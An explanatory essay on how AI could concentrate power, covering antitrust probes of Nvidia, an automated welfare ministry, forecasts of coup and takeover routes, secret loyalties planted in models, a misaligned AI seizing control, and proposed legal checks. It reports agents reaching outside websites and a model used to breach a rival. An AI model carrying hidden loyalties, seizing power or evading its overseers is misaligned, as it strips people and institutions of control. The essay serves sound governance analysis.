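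The best evidence of how entrenched Nvidia is comes from what happens when others try to limit it, and in autumn 2026 many were trying. The Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). A years-long antitrust investigation was also continuing (Hess, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, 2026).

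In November, Nvidia faced an independent board investigation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and senior Democrats in Congress then opened an inquiry into the Trump administration's dealings with the company (Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) describes growing questions about Nvidia's financial disclosures and its dealings with a Singaporean company that American authorities had investigated over suspected chip shipments to China.

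The many investigations into Nvidia suggest that it isn't beyond outside control, but they work as checks only if Nvidia changes its conduct. The decision on the Hugging Face purchase should be better evidence. If the department blocks the purchase or imposes conditions, and Nvidia complies, somebody can still limit the company. Approval would be harder to interpret, because officials might just have found the purchase harmless.

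A government might use AI to combine street cameras, phone locations and social media posts into a daily list of people likely to organise protests. Other groups can buy similar software, but only the government has the cameras and the police, so AI gives it an unequal advantage. The system monitors nearly everyone, but to show that it disempowers them, an investigator would have to find things they have stopped doing, such as joining protests or phoning journalists, and compare their behaviour with that of people in a region where the system started later.

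Last year a court ordered the police to take journalists off the list, and the police did so within a month. As long as the police obey such orders, the government's power isn't entrenched. An analyst should record what happens after each ruling, because judges can keep issuing orders after the police stop obeying them. If the police complied with nine of ten rulings against them one year and four of ten the next, a count of rulings would miss the drop in compliance.

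A court's power to check a government also depends on who enforces its rulings. Human officers can refuse a minister's instruction to ignore a court. If the government replaces them with an AI system that follows only the minister's instructions, the court's next ruling may have no effect, even though the laws and the judges are the same.

At the welfare ministry, the company gained power through AI, and claimants lost the chance to talk to someone who could decide their case. Claimants are a small minority in one country, so this example can't meet Stead and Hobbs's test however badly it turns out. But two of Stead and Hobbs's entrenchment mechanisms apply: the ministry no longer needs the caseworkers it dismissed, and it depends on the system.

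Whether the ministry can reverse this depends partly on timing. Suppose training new caseworkers takes two years, and the last people who could train them retire in four. The ministry then has to start within two years. Its three-year contract has just begun, so if officials wait until renewal to reconsider, they will be a year too late, and the arrangement will have become hard to undo without anyone choosing that. They could still rebuild from old files or hire from abroad, but it would be slower and more expensive.

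### What would show that a loss is permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. Dependence or a temporary loss of control isn't enough, and people who haven't recovered their influence after ten years might still recover it later. They distinguish the influence people have now from the chance that they will avoid losing it permanently, which they define as a conditional probability:

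Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | the hazardous process occurs)

People's current influence and Q can differ widely. People under a military junta may have almost no influence today, but Q could be fairly high if the junta relies on conscripts. Citizens of a democracy that is automating its army and police might have far more influence now but a lower Q.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate Q for any real case. Even a well-supported estimate of 0.1 would be a forecast, not proof that a concentration was already entrenched. To prove that, an analyst would have to explain why each way of reversing the concentration, such as an election, a strike, a mutiny or foreign pressure, would no longer work.

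### Smaller dangers

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a more useful test for cases like the ministry's. The risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. Marciniak doesn't consider a company's size wrong in itself.

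Disability benefit is important to those who need it, the ministry can't easily replace the company, and nobody at the ministry can explain the model. The only doubt is whether claimants can effectively challenge a refusal. They can appeal, but in the earlier example appeals reversed just 4% of refusals. The case is therefore probably dangerous for claimants, though far from extreme. By contrast, a firm that supplies all the ministry's paper has a local monopoly, but the ministry could replace it in a week.

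Marciniak adds that concentration can affect rights even when a system's output is accurate. A claimant who is correctly refused may still have no way to find out why.

### Warning signs

By the time anyone can confirm that a concentration of power is entrenched, it is too late to prevent that. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want authorities to monitor power continuously and agree in advance on what should trigger action. Otherwise, they warn, policymakers may mistake a temporary surge for a lasting change and intervene too early or too late.

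One worrying sign is an actor that leads in several kinds of power at once. The forum essay illustrates why this is unusual with a powerful FBI official, who may struggle to become rich or famous. An analyst needs separate evidence for each kind of power. For example, if Nvidia bought Hugging Face, it would control another part of the AI supply chain, but that would mostly add to its economic power.

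Checks that repeatedly fail are stronger evidence of a dangerous concentration because they show how the actor behaves under pressure, but a single failure means little. If a regulator normally wins half its cases against large firms, it would lose five in a row by chance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so five straight losses to one company deserve attention. However, the company may have obeyed the law, or the regulator may have started to bring weaker cases.

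Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also suggest scoring how quickly or violently each balance of power might shift, and treating higher scores as more urgent. This could help early on, but an entrenched regime may be calm because nobody can challenge it. At the ministry, the price doubled in one negotiation and might then stay flat for years. An analyst who looked only for fast swings would become less concerned just as the company's position became secure.

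The last proposed sign of a dangerous concentration is a numerical threshold. The proposal is to act when an index of market concentration, or a gap in epistemic power, passes a defined level, but it doesn't say what the levels should be. Competition authorities have a threshold for screening mergers, but there is no accepted equivalent for control over facts.

They also want the people affected to be able to report that a check is failing. At the ministry this might work better than any index, because the advice centre could notice a problem long before it appeared in national statistics.

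### Aspiration and stability

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues judge whether a shift in power is good or bad overall using two dimensions, aspiration and stability, which together form four quadrants. Aspiration covers people's freedom to act, how widely opportunity is shared, the climate for new ideas, and trust. Stability covers whether power is shared, whether actors can check one another, and whether the system can absorb shocks.

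| | Low aspiration | High aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| **High stability** | Surviving not Thriving: orderly, but over-regulated or authoritarian | High Potential: broad opportunity and balanced power |
| **Low stability** | Fragile Collapse: severe imbalances and little trust | Creative Chaos: plenty of freedom and ideas, but a risk of collapse |

They usually want society to be in the "High Potential" quadrant, which they compare to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's "narrow corridor" between a repressive state and violent disorder. They suggest measuring aspiration with indicators such as the number of new companies, the geographic spread of compute, and public trust. For stability, they suggest market concentration, how well accountability works, and how much the system swings during a shock.

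The matrix has no thresholds, and no weights for combining the indicators. Two analysts could agree on every figure and still put a country in different quadrants, because one gave more weight to new companies and the other to trust.

The definition of stability is also a problem. It includes shared power, yet Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe "Surviving not Thriving", a high-stability quadrant, as having concentrated power. An analyst could therefore rate a calm dictatorship as stable because it has few shocks, or as unstable because few people hold power. Since a calm dictatorship is one of the main things such a test should identify, it is safer to report the indicators separately.

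### Spreading power can also be dangerous

If many people have a dangerous technology, any one of them could cause a disaster. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add that the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everyone, for example by releasing a model that others consider too dangerous. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to greatly increase that number.

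The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access to a dangerous capability independently has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. If 30,000 people have access, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3% a year, and if three million do, it is about 95%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most attempts might fail, but wider access can turn a remote danger into a likely one.

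Competition between developers can also lead them to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer wouldn't face this pressure, that misuse would be less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, and that a world ruled by one country would have no wars between great powers. But it argues that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce these risks without concentrating power, and that the struggle to take charge could make everybody more reckless. This last point seems especially strong, because the benefits of concentrating power would arrive only after somebody had won.

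The two dangers can also make each other worse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments afraid of misuse might watch everyone closely and restrict AI to a trusted few, which could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is automatically safe. Concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it would fail. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who predicts disaster from wide access, and the answer will depend on what the model can do. Wide access to a model that can design a pathogen could be catastrophic, but wide access to one that assesses disability claims carries no comparable risk. The ministry's company therefore can't use the danger of bioweapons to justify being the only supplier.

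### When AI systems hold the power

An AI takeover could itself be an extreme concentration of power. If one system seized control against the wishes of its owner and user, it would count as an actor, nearly everyone would lose power, and the result might be permanent. There is also no sharp line between human and AI control. A president who follows an AI adviser's every recommendation might be somewhere in between.

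People and AI systems could each gain power deliberately or without trying. A general might plan a coup with loyal AI, and a misaligned system might plan its own takeover. But owners could grow more powerful because wages disappear, and AI systems could end up making most decisions because each firm found them cheaper than people. Whether a change is deliberate doesn't determine how fast it happens. A leader might take ten years to weaken the courts, while companies racing to release extremely persuasive AI could quickly and unintentionally cause people to lose track of what was true.

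However, people could lose power to AI without power becoming concentrated. If thousands of AI systems with different aims ran the economy and the government, power would be widely spread, but no human would have any. People would be just as powerless, yet this wouldn't meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires a single actor or a small group. It therefore makes sense to ask who has lost power before counting how many actors have gained it.

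### Questions for judging a case

1. Who has lost the ability to do something, and how many people are affected? Evidence can often answer this today, through comparisons of what people did before and after, but it may miss those who have stopped wanting what they lost.
2. Who gained power as a result, and did AI make the difference? Contracts, sales figures and records of who has access can answer much of this today.
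3. When somebody last tried to stop them, did they change their conduct? This is answerable today wherever somebody has tried.
4. Do they lead in several kinds of power, with separate evidence for each? Only partly answerable, because the kinds have no common scale.
5. How long would it take to undo the arrangement, and will the means of undoing it last that long? A single ministry can find out with a drill. For a whole country, the answer is mostly guesswork.
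6. Would it be more dangerous to spread the same capability widely? Partly answerable, by testing what a particular model enables an untrained person to do.
7. Could the loss become permanent? For now, there are only forecasts.

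## Estimating the routes to extreme concentration

A single percentage for the likelihood of a permanent loss of power gives critics little to argue with, so analysts break the forecast into routes. For each route, they specify who would end up in control, that actor's starting position, and the checks it would have to get past.

Most of this estimate comes from the map of checks. The analyst takes one person, lists what everyone else could do to stop them, and asks which of those checks AI could disable. Suppose the welfare minister wants to refuse disability claims from a district that votes for the opposition. Before the AI system, all forty caseworkers who handled that district would have had to cooperate. If each had a 10% chance of refusing or phoning a newspaper, independently of the others, there was about a 1.5% chance that none of them would (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Now the minister needs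 only one engineer to change a setting. If the engineer also has a 10% chance of objecting, the plan has a 90% chance of going through.

The 1.5% is probably too low, because when people in an office are frightened, one person's silence tends to go with everyone else's. But even if the minister's chances used to be 30%, they have tripled without any change in the law.

### Coups that need fewer people

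*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole countries. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the capabilities that would make a coup possible.

The summary post *AI-enabled coups* (2025) compares such coups with an AI takeover. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup, the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. The post describes coups as about as important as takeover but much more neglected. Progress on alignment does little to prevent coups, since plotters would want an AI that reliably does as they ask.

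The first risk factor removes the need for willing subordinates. A leader who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to the press, and a leader who expects this may never try. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a military leader or hostile foreign government finding a way to make military AI loyal to them, and political leaders, elected or not, using AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition.

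Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why autocrats would find this attractive. No dictator can rule alone, and the most capable subordinates are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyalty over talent, and their states have governed badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers two ways to avoid this trade-off. It can replace officials, or it can watch them without relying on informants who have interests of their own, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending.

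Replacing officials with AI may not free a ruler from depending on people. Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king has his ministers killed and merges himself with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep and his dreams conspire against him. A real ruler who replaced ten thousand officials with one AI system would still need people to train, host and repair it. Each of those engineers might have more leverage than any of the officials did, much as the welfare ministry's company gained leverage when the caseworkers left. An analyst should therefore count the people a ruler would still need after automation, rather than assume there would be none.

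Secret loyalties threaten the check that comes from the risk of discovery. A human conspiracy becomes riskier with every recruit, because any of them might confess. A loyalty hidden in a widely used model would be present in every copy without any recruiting. Officials would believe the system served the state when it actually served whoever had planted the loyalty. Under the counting rule, the power would belong to that person, who might not be on the map.

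The risk from hidden loyalties is hard to estimate because we would expect to find none whether there were none or someone had hidden them well. Finding none is stronger evidence that none exist if testers can reliably find loyalties that colleagues have planted for practice.

Exclusive access weakens a different check, the ability of opponents to respond with similar expertise. An ambitious leader normally has to attract strategists, programmers and lawyers, and rivals hire from the same pool. With sole access to a far more capable AI, the leader would have all the expertise they wanted, while the courts, the opposition and the newspapers would have no comparable help. Exclusive access also makes a secret loyalty harder to detect, because outsiders can't test the AI.

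Davidson and colleagues focus on how someone could seize a country. They think that similar methods might work on the whole world, and that the best strategy for a would-be world ruler might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. Someone who had taken over one country would still face other countries' armed forces, so we can infer little about the chance of a world takeover from an estimate of the chance of a national coup.

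### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published on 26 November 2026 by a writer who uses the name nonplus, gives a probability for each of the main routes. It appeared on the forum LessWrong and in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*. The overall estimate is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

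Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 of the 23 percentage points, which leaves about 15 for everything else. Routes that involve a head of government must therefore account for roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

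The autocratic route has few obstacles at home, because the ruler already controls the police and the courts and needs no coup. The main obstacle is the technological race. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and an autocracy would have to close that gap or find a way around it. It would then have to turn a lead in AI into control over countries with nuclear weapons.

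A democratic leader's country may already be ahead in AI, but courts, legislators, voters and rival companies stand in the way of concentrating power. An alliance with an AI company helps because the leader has legal authority and armed forces, while the company has the AI and the staff who understand it.

A company leader acting alone has to get past the government of the company's home country. According to nonplus, this is the main reason these routes are less likely, since a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

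The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports part of this, since the government could quickly hurt a leading AI company and a rival was willing to take that company's place. The dispute also shows one obstacle to an alliance, because a judge blocked several of the government's measures.

There is less evidence that governments can see what is happening, since they relied heavily on OpenAI and outside researchers to learn what the company's agents had done. A government that finds out months later may still have the power to stop a company, but it may be too late to use it.

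### What the 23% is a percentage of

The 23% estimate applies only if both assumptions hold. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, alignment has a 50% chance of being solved. Both conditions then hold with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance that they hold and a tiny group takes control is 0.4 × 0.23, or about 9%. The total would be a little higher if a small group could also gain lasting control without these conditions. Quoting the 23% without its assumptions would make the risk in this example look more than double what it is.

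The cut-off matters too, because a ruling council of thirty wouldn't count, however powerless everyone else became, even though it could easily meet Stead and Hobbs's test. Controlling humanity's future is also much harder than controlling a country, so a dictator who ruled half the world but had to bargain with the other half wouldn't count either.

These details explain why forecasts that sound alike are hard to compare. The March 2026 simulation put the chance of a stable autocracy or its equivalent within twenty years at 55–65%, more than twice nonplus's figure. But it has a different time limit, doesn't mention 25 people, and doesn't depend on the same conditions. The two authors might disagree sharply, or they might mostly be answering different questions. To find out, each would have to estimate the other's outcome.

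### How guesses become a number

The published ranges are wide, and nonplus says that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. To see what such a model can add, take an invented one with four steps for the alliance between a democratic leader and a company:

1. The company develops AI far ahead of everyone else's.
2. The head of government and the company agree to use it to take control.
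3. Courts, legislators, officials and voters fail to stop them.
4. Other countries fail to stop them.

If each of the four steps has a probability of 0.6, the route has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At 0.7 per step the result is 24%, and at 0.5 it is 6%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, but the result varies about fourfold between them, so the honest way to present such estimates is as wide ranges.

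Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A leader who has secured the world's best AI will find it easier to outmanoeuvre a court than one who hasn't. An analyst who judges the court's chances of stopping the leader by its present record will therefore underestimate the route's probability, and the error will grow with the number of steps.

Suppose the author's gut estimate for this route is 25% and the model gives 13%. The average of the two is 19%. This can be a sensible compromise, because intuition may pick up things the steps leave out, and working through the steps may expose wishful or fearful thinking. But the two figures aren't independent. If the author underestimates the courts, both will be too high, and agreement between them wouldn't show that they're right.

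A model does make disagreement more productive, because everyone can see which step is in dispute and how much it changes the result. A constitutional lawyer with no opinion on who will control humanity's future may still have a well-informed one on the probability of the third step. If the lawyer puts it at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the estimate for the whole route falls from 13% to about 4%.

Asking more people for estimates would help only if they hadn't all learned from one another. Hadshar, who works at Forethought, co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration. Forethought's newsletter also published nonplus's estimates. These publications come from a small group of people who share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. A better panel would include historians of coups, serving officers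 and people who have run large government departments. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 50%, that spread would be more informative than the average.

### When a few months is a long time

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to think the company routes deserve more attention. The argument starts from defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already have to use it to find and fix software flaws fast enough, and auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud. Eventually every country's armed forces might rely on AI for protection from everyone else's AI.

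This works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, so nobody has had to depend on only one of them. Cotra worries that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability.

The arithmetic is easy to illustrate. Suppose some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, and the leader is three months ahead:

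| Capability doubles every | The leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Two weeks | About 90 times |

These rates are invented, and an AI that scores 90 times as high on some measure wouldn't necessarily have 90 times as much power. But they show how a lead that hardly matters to customers today could become decisive even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead.

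Cotra describes two things the company might do next. It might sell its AI to the government, so that the police and the military came to rely on a system that was actually loyal to the company or its chief executive. This would combine exclusive access with secret loyalty. Or it might keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

It is debatable whether three months would be enough. If the second company improves at the same pace, it will reach the leader's present level in three months, however large the gap looks today, so the leader has to gain a lasting advantage before then. It could break into its rivals' computers and sabotage them in that time, but building weapons requires factories, materials and tests, which are harder to speed up than research. Cotra says the argument depends on how quickly AI improves, and thinks there is a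 good chance that a company with a small lead would pull far ahead.

Recent evidence mostly supports the premise that AI is speeding up AI research. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that month that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this statement but advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, because they keep releasing more capable models while calling for a slower pace. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the companies' promises, but it gives little reason to doubt that their research has become faster,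 which the new models tend to confirm.

However, a leader with faster research may still be unable to keep its discoveries secret. Hashim and colleagues also report that security researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to hack into OpenAI and gain access to many of its algorithmic secrets. If outsiders can do this, a rival or a foreign government probably can too. Such a theft could quickly erase a lead that depends on secret methods, but not one that depends on owning more chips. An analyst estimating how long a lead would last should find out which kind it is.

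### Would the government step in first?

A reader called Linch commented on Cotra's article that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch gaining a great deal of control over what the most capable models are trained to aim for and when companies can release them. Linch found this fairly concerning too, because it has its own risks of concentrated power.

This reply fits well with nonplus's estimates. It explains why a company leader acting alone might fail, but the danger remains. If a government takes over the leading company, exclusive access moves from a chief executive to a president, who already commands an army. Some of the 8% in the estimates would then shift to the routes involving a head of government, and the total could rise.

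The timing of a takeover is uncertain. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that on 4 October 2026 the American president named four officials to lead the new force, which has no statutory authority. It can advise and coordinate but can't take over a company on its own authority. A few weeks earlier, leaders of the major AI companies had asked for slower development and urgent federal legislation. According to Hashim and colleagues, the president responded by denouncing a conspiracy against AI and declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

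A president who believes that remark might leave the companies alone so that they can win. The president might instead decide that something so important shouldn't belong to a private company, especially if one company moved far ahead. The government has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the government's terms.

A government's speed may be a bigger problem than its willingness to intervene. The Pentagon took more than six months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, even though it had alternatives and a presidential order. If a company's three-month lead is enough to overpower a government, the government would have to step in before the lead became obvious, when the case for doing so would look weakest. The right moment would be especially hard to judge if the company used its best model only internally.

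An arrangement somewhere in between is also possible. A government might leave a company in private hands but place officials inside it, approve its releases and become its largest customer. The company would still be formally independent, but in practice the arrangement could closely resemble the alliance that nonplus considers one of the two most likely routes.

### No coup at all

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a slower route, in which nobody seizes power. She imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People are getting rich, so they don't object. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes the information people get and the ideologies they adopt. In the end, perhaps only a handful of people control the political decisions that matter.

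This story depends on several changes happening together. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes companies running millions of superintelligent AI systems that think many times faster than people. As these systems replace workers, people lose the influence that came with being needed, while the owners of the AI can buy more influence. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people lose influence this way. Existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and Hadshar doubts that they will automatically work in much faster institutions.

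The public may also become less able to see power concentrating. If people learn about the world mainly through AI systems that a few companies run, they depend on those companies for evidence about the companies themselves. Opponents of a coup can identify when it happened and who led it, but when power shifts gradually, each change might look like an ordinary election, merger or policy.

The probability of this route is harder to estimate than that of a coup, because there is no single event to forecast. Suppose a hundred rich families influence policy, but five usually get their way when they disagree with the rest. Someone could reasonably say that the five families control policy, or that all hundred do, or that voters still do because they could elect somebody else. An analyst would have to choose a measure in advance, such as how often government policy changes when a large majority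 of the public wants it to and the richest donors don't.

The story's weakest point may be the assumption that voters would stay satisfied. Rich people in today's democracies still argue fiercely about wars, schools and religion. Comfort might make them less likely to revolt, but it doesn't stop them from caring who decides. The small group would also have to stay united for a long time. If two oligarchs fell out, each would have a reason to reveal what the other was doing and appeal to voters for support.

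### What would change the estimates

Forecasters can say in advance what would raise or lower their estimates for the rest of the century. Others can then check whether the forecasters follow their own rules, even though nobody can check the forecasts themselves by waiting for the result.

Evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is if the world is heading for extreme concentration than if it isn't. A probability of 23% is the same as odds of about 0.3 to 1. An observation that is three times as likely in the first case as in the second raises the odds to 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47%. One that is a third as likely lowers the probability to 9%. An observation that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change the forecast, however alarming it is. A president's boast about winning the AI race is probably close to this, since presidents of all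 kinds would make it in either case.

The table lists some observations that ought to matter more. The choice is this reference's own.

| Observation | Route it bears on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models match the best American ones despite having far less compute | An autocracy overtakes the democracies | Up |
| A president gains the power to decide what a leading company's models must obey, and no court or legislature can review it | A head of government allied with a company | Up |
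| One company's best internal model pulls further ahead of its rivals each quarter | A company leader alone | Up |
| Armies automate but keep human officers who can refuse an unlawful order, and some do refuse | Any coup that depends on loyal AI | Down |
| Outside testers reliably find secret loyalties that colleagues have planted for practice | Any coup that depends on secret loyalties | Down |
| Elections continue, but policy stops responding to large majorities | The slow route without a coup | Up |

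Some of these observations would make one route more likely and another less likely. If a government took over the leading company, a coup by the company's chief executive would become much less likely, but the president would have fewer checks to overcome. The routes are also mutually exclusive, since two small groups can't both control the future. Blocking one ambitious person may therefore leave the way open for another, so an analyst shouldn't assume that closing off the company routes would lower the total by the full eight points.

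The ministry can forecast much smaller routes of its own, and can catch a common mistake by making each forecast twice. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the company will effectively set benefit policy within ten years at 10%. A week later, the analyst separately estimates the chance that this will happen mainly through the company's prices (6%), through model updates that nobody checks (5%), or through the statistics officials rely on (4%). These add up to 15%, although the analyst has only divided the same outcome into routes. A described route is easier to imagine than a vague one, so a longer list can make the same outcome seem more likely. Forecasters can test for this by merging two routes, or splitting one, and asking somebody who hasn't seen the first version for a new total.

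## Choosing remedies and checking their side effects

A welfare minister who wanted to refuse claims from an opposition district once needed forty caseworkers to cooperate, but with an automated system needs only one engineer. A new law against such refusals would do little, because they are presumably illegal already. Requiring the appeals tribunal to approve every change to the system's settings might help more, since the minister can't dismiss the tribunal. But this would also give the tribunal an unintended veto over benefit policy.

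To choose a remedy from a map of power, an analyst names the check that failed, finds an actor who could restore it, and asks who gains power from the fix. Every remedy shifts power, and its title may be a poor guide to who gains. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

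Companies often know best where the risks are, so a bill isn't bad just because a company wrote it. The analyst can list what the government could force the company to do before the bill passes, then make the same list for after it passes. If the second list is shorter, the company has gained.

### Dividing authority

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues base their design on the American constitution. Thomas Jefferson wanted to spread power out to protect liberty, while Alexander Hamilton wanted a central government strong enough to hold the country together. James Madison's system combined both aims. The researchers see the same disagreement today between people who want freedom to build AI and those who want strong central controls, and they would again combine the two. Distributed measures let people experiment, compete and refuse, while central measures deal with shocks and catastrophic risks,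 which scattered bodies handle badly.

The table gives their eight examples. The last two columns are this reference's own.

| Measure | Type | Who gains power | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities can veto an AI system after an assessment of its impact | Distributed | Local residents and councils | People's treatment depends on where they live |
| Public, private and open-source developers compete | Distributed | Customers | Rivals neglect safety to keep up |
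| A human can override AI in high-stakes decisions | Distributed | Front-line staff | Staff approve everything and take the blame |
| AI's authority to decide expires unless somebody renews it | Distributed | Whoever votes on renewal | Renewal becomes routine |
| Those who deploy AI must act in the interest of the people affected | Central | Those people, and the courts | Deployers avoid difficult cases |
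| Independent inspectors can demand documents | Central | The inspectors | Companies court the inspectors |
| The law bars AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum | Central | Judges and officials | Officials consult AI unofficially |
| The public has its own AI capacity | Central | The state | The state can also use it for surveillance |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, because companies find ways around rules and states that gain one power expand into neighbouring areas. They therefore suggest combining measures. To limit AI's influence over what people accept as fact, for example, they propose disclosure rules, public AI, expert councils and an individual right to contest decisions.

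They would also allow temporary centralisation when AI advances quickly and creates risks for the whole system. This is the weakest part of the design, because AI has been advancing quickly for years and an emergency tied to rapid progress could last indefinitely. The researchers also warn that crisis powers tend to become routine. The expiry dates they propose should apply to any central body that gains power this way.

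Their account of American history also gives some reason to be modest about designing checks on power. They acknowledge that many of the country's most durable checks developed piecemeal, often unintentionally. A government that follows this example would try a few measures, see how companies and officials respond, and keep the ones that work.

The researchers also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. They want central bodies to be small and have real authority, and local ones to act as fast as software does. The welfare ministry could easily get this wrong. If the company updates its model every week and an oversight committee takes three months to review an update, the company will have put about thirteen newer versions into use by the time the committee reports. An observer can identify such a committee by checking how often it has changed or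 stopped something and how long that took.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra has a narrower aim, which is to prevent the leading AI company from gaining the power of a state. One obvious remedy is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this would be hard to engineer, and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. One of her readers, Nate Sharpe, suggested avoiding the dilemma by not automating AI research to that point at all. Cotra instead proposes two legal requirements:

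1. A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
2. A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and must have internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

The rule on sales addresses exclusive access by letting rivals, courts and armed forces rent whatever the company uses, so they could defend themselves with AI of the same quality. It also helps safety, because a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it.

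The main side effect is wider access to dangerous capabilities. A company could also comply without giving outsiders much. It might run a million copies for its own research and sell access to a thousand, or charge a price that only a few governments could pay. Verification therefore has to cover how much computing the company and its customers each get, as well as which models they can use. An inspector could compare the model files running on internal servers with those of the models on sale, then check what share of the company's chips serves customers. The law would also have to define "use". Many of the OpenAI agents that reached outside websites were in training or evaluation, and OpenAI might not have regarded that as using them.

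Automation removes the subordinate who might refuse an unlawful order, and the rule on obedience would replace that check. If the welfare minister told a law-abiding system to refuse one district's claims, it would decline, as some of the caseworkers might have done. The rule strengthens legislatures and courts against both companies and ministers, as long as the law is decent. In a country where the ruler writes the laws and appoints the judges, an AI that reliably obeys the law also obeys the ruler. Even in a democracy, the law can be unclear when the system has to act. Two American courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a model that had to choose between them would in effect apply its developer's judgement about how to settle legal doubts.

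To check this rule, an outsider would need to see the training data, the written instructions and a record of who changed them. Testing the finished model isn't enough, because a well-hidden loyalty might appear only in circumstances the testers didn't think of.

Cotra accepts that both rules need a third party to verify compliance. A study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, shows how hard that can be. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version and, to avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

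Readers of that assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still can't check for themselves. Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies especially to Cotra's worry, because a company with a lead will most want to hide the methods that would best help a competitor catch up. An inspector with a legal duty to report to a court or a closed parliamentary committee could reveal more without handing the methods to rivals.

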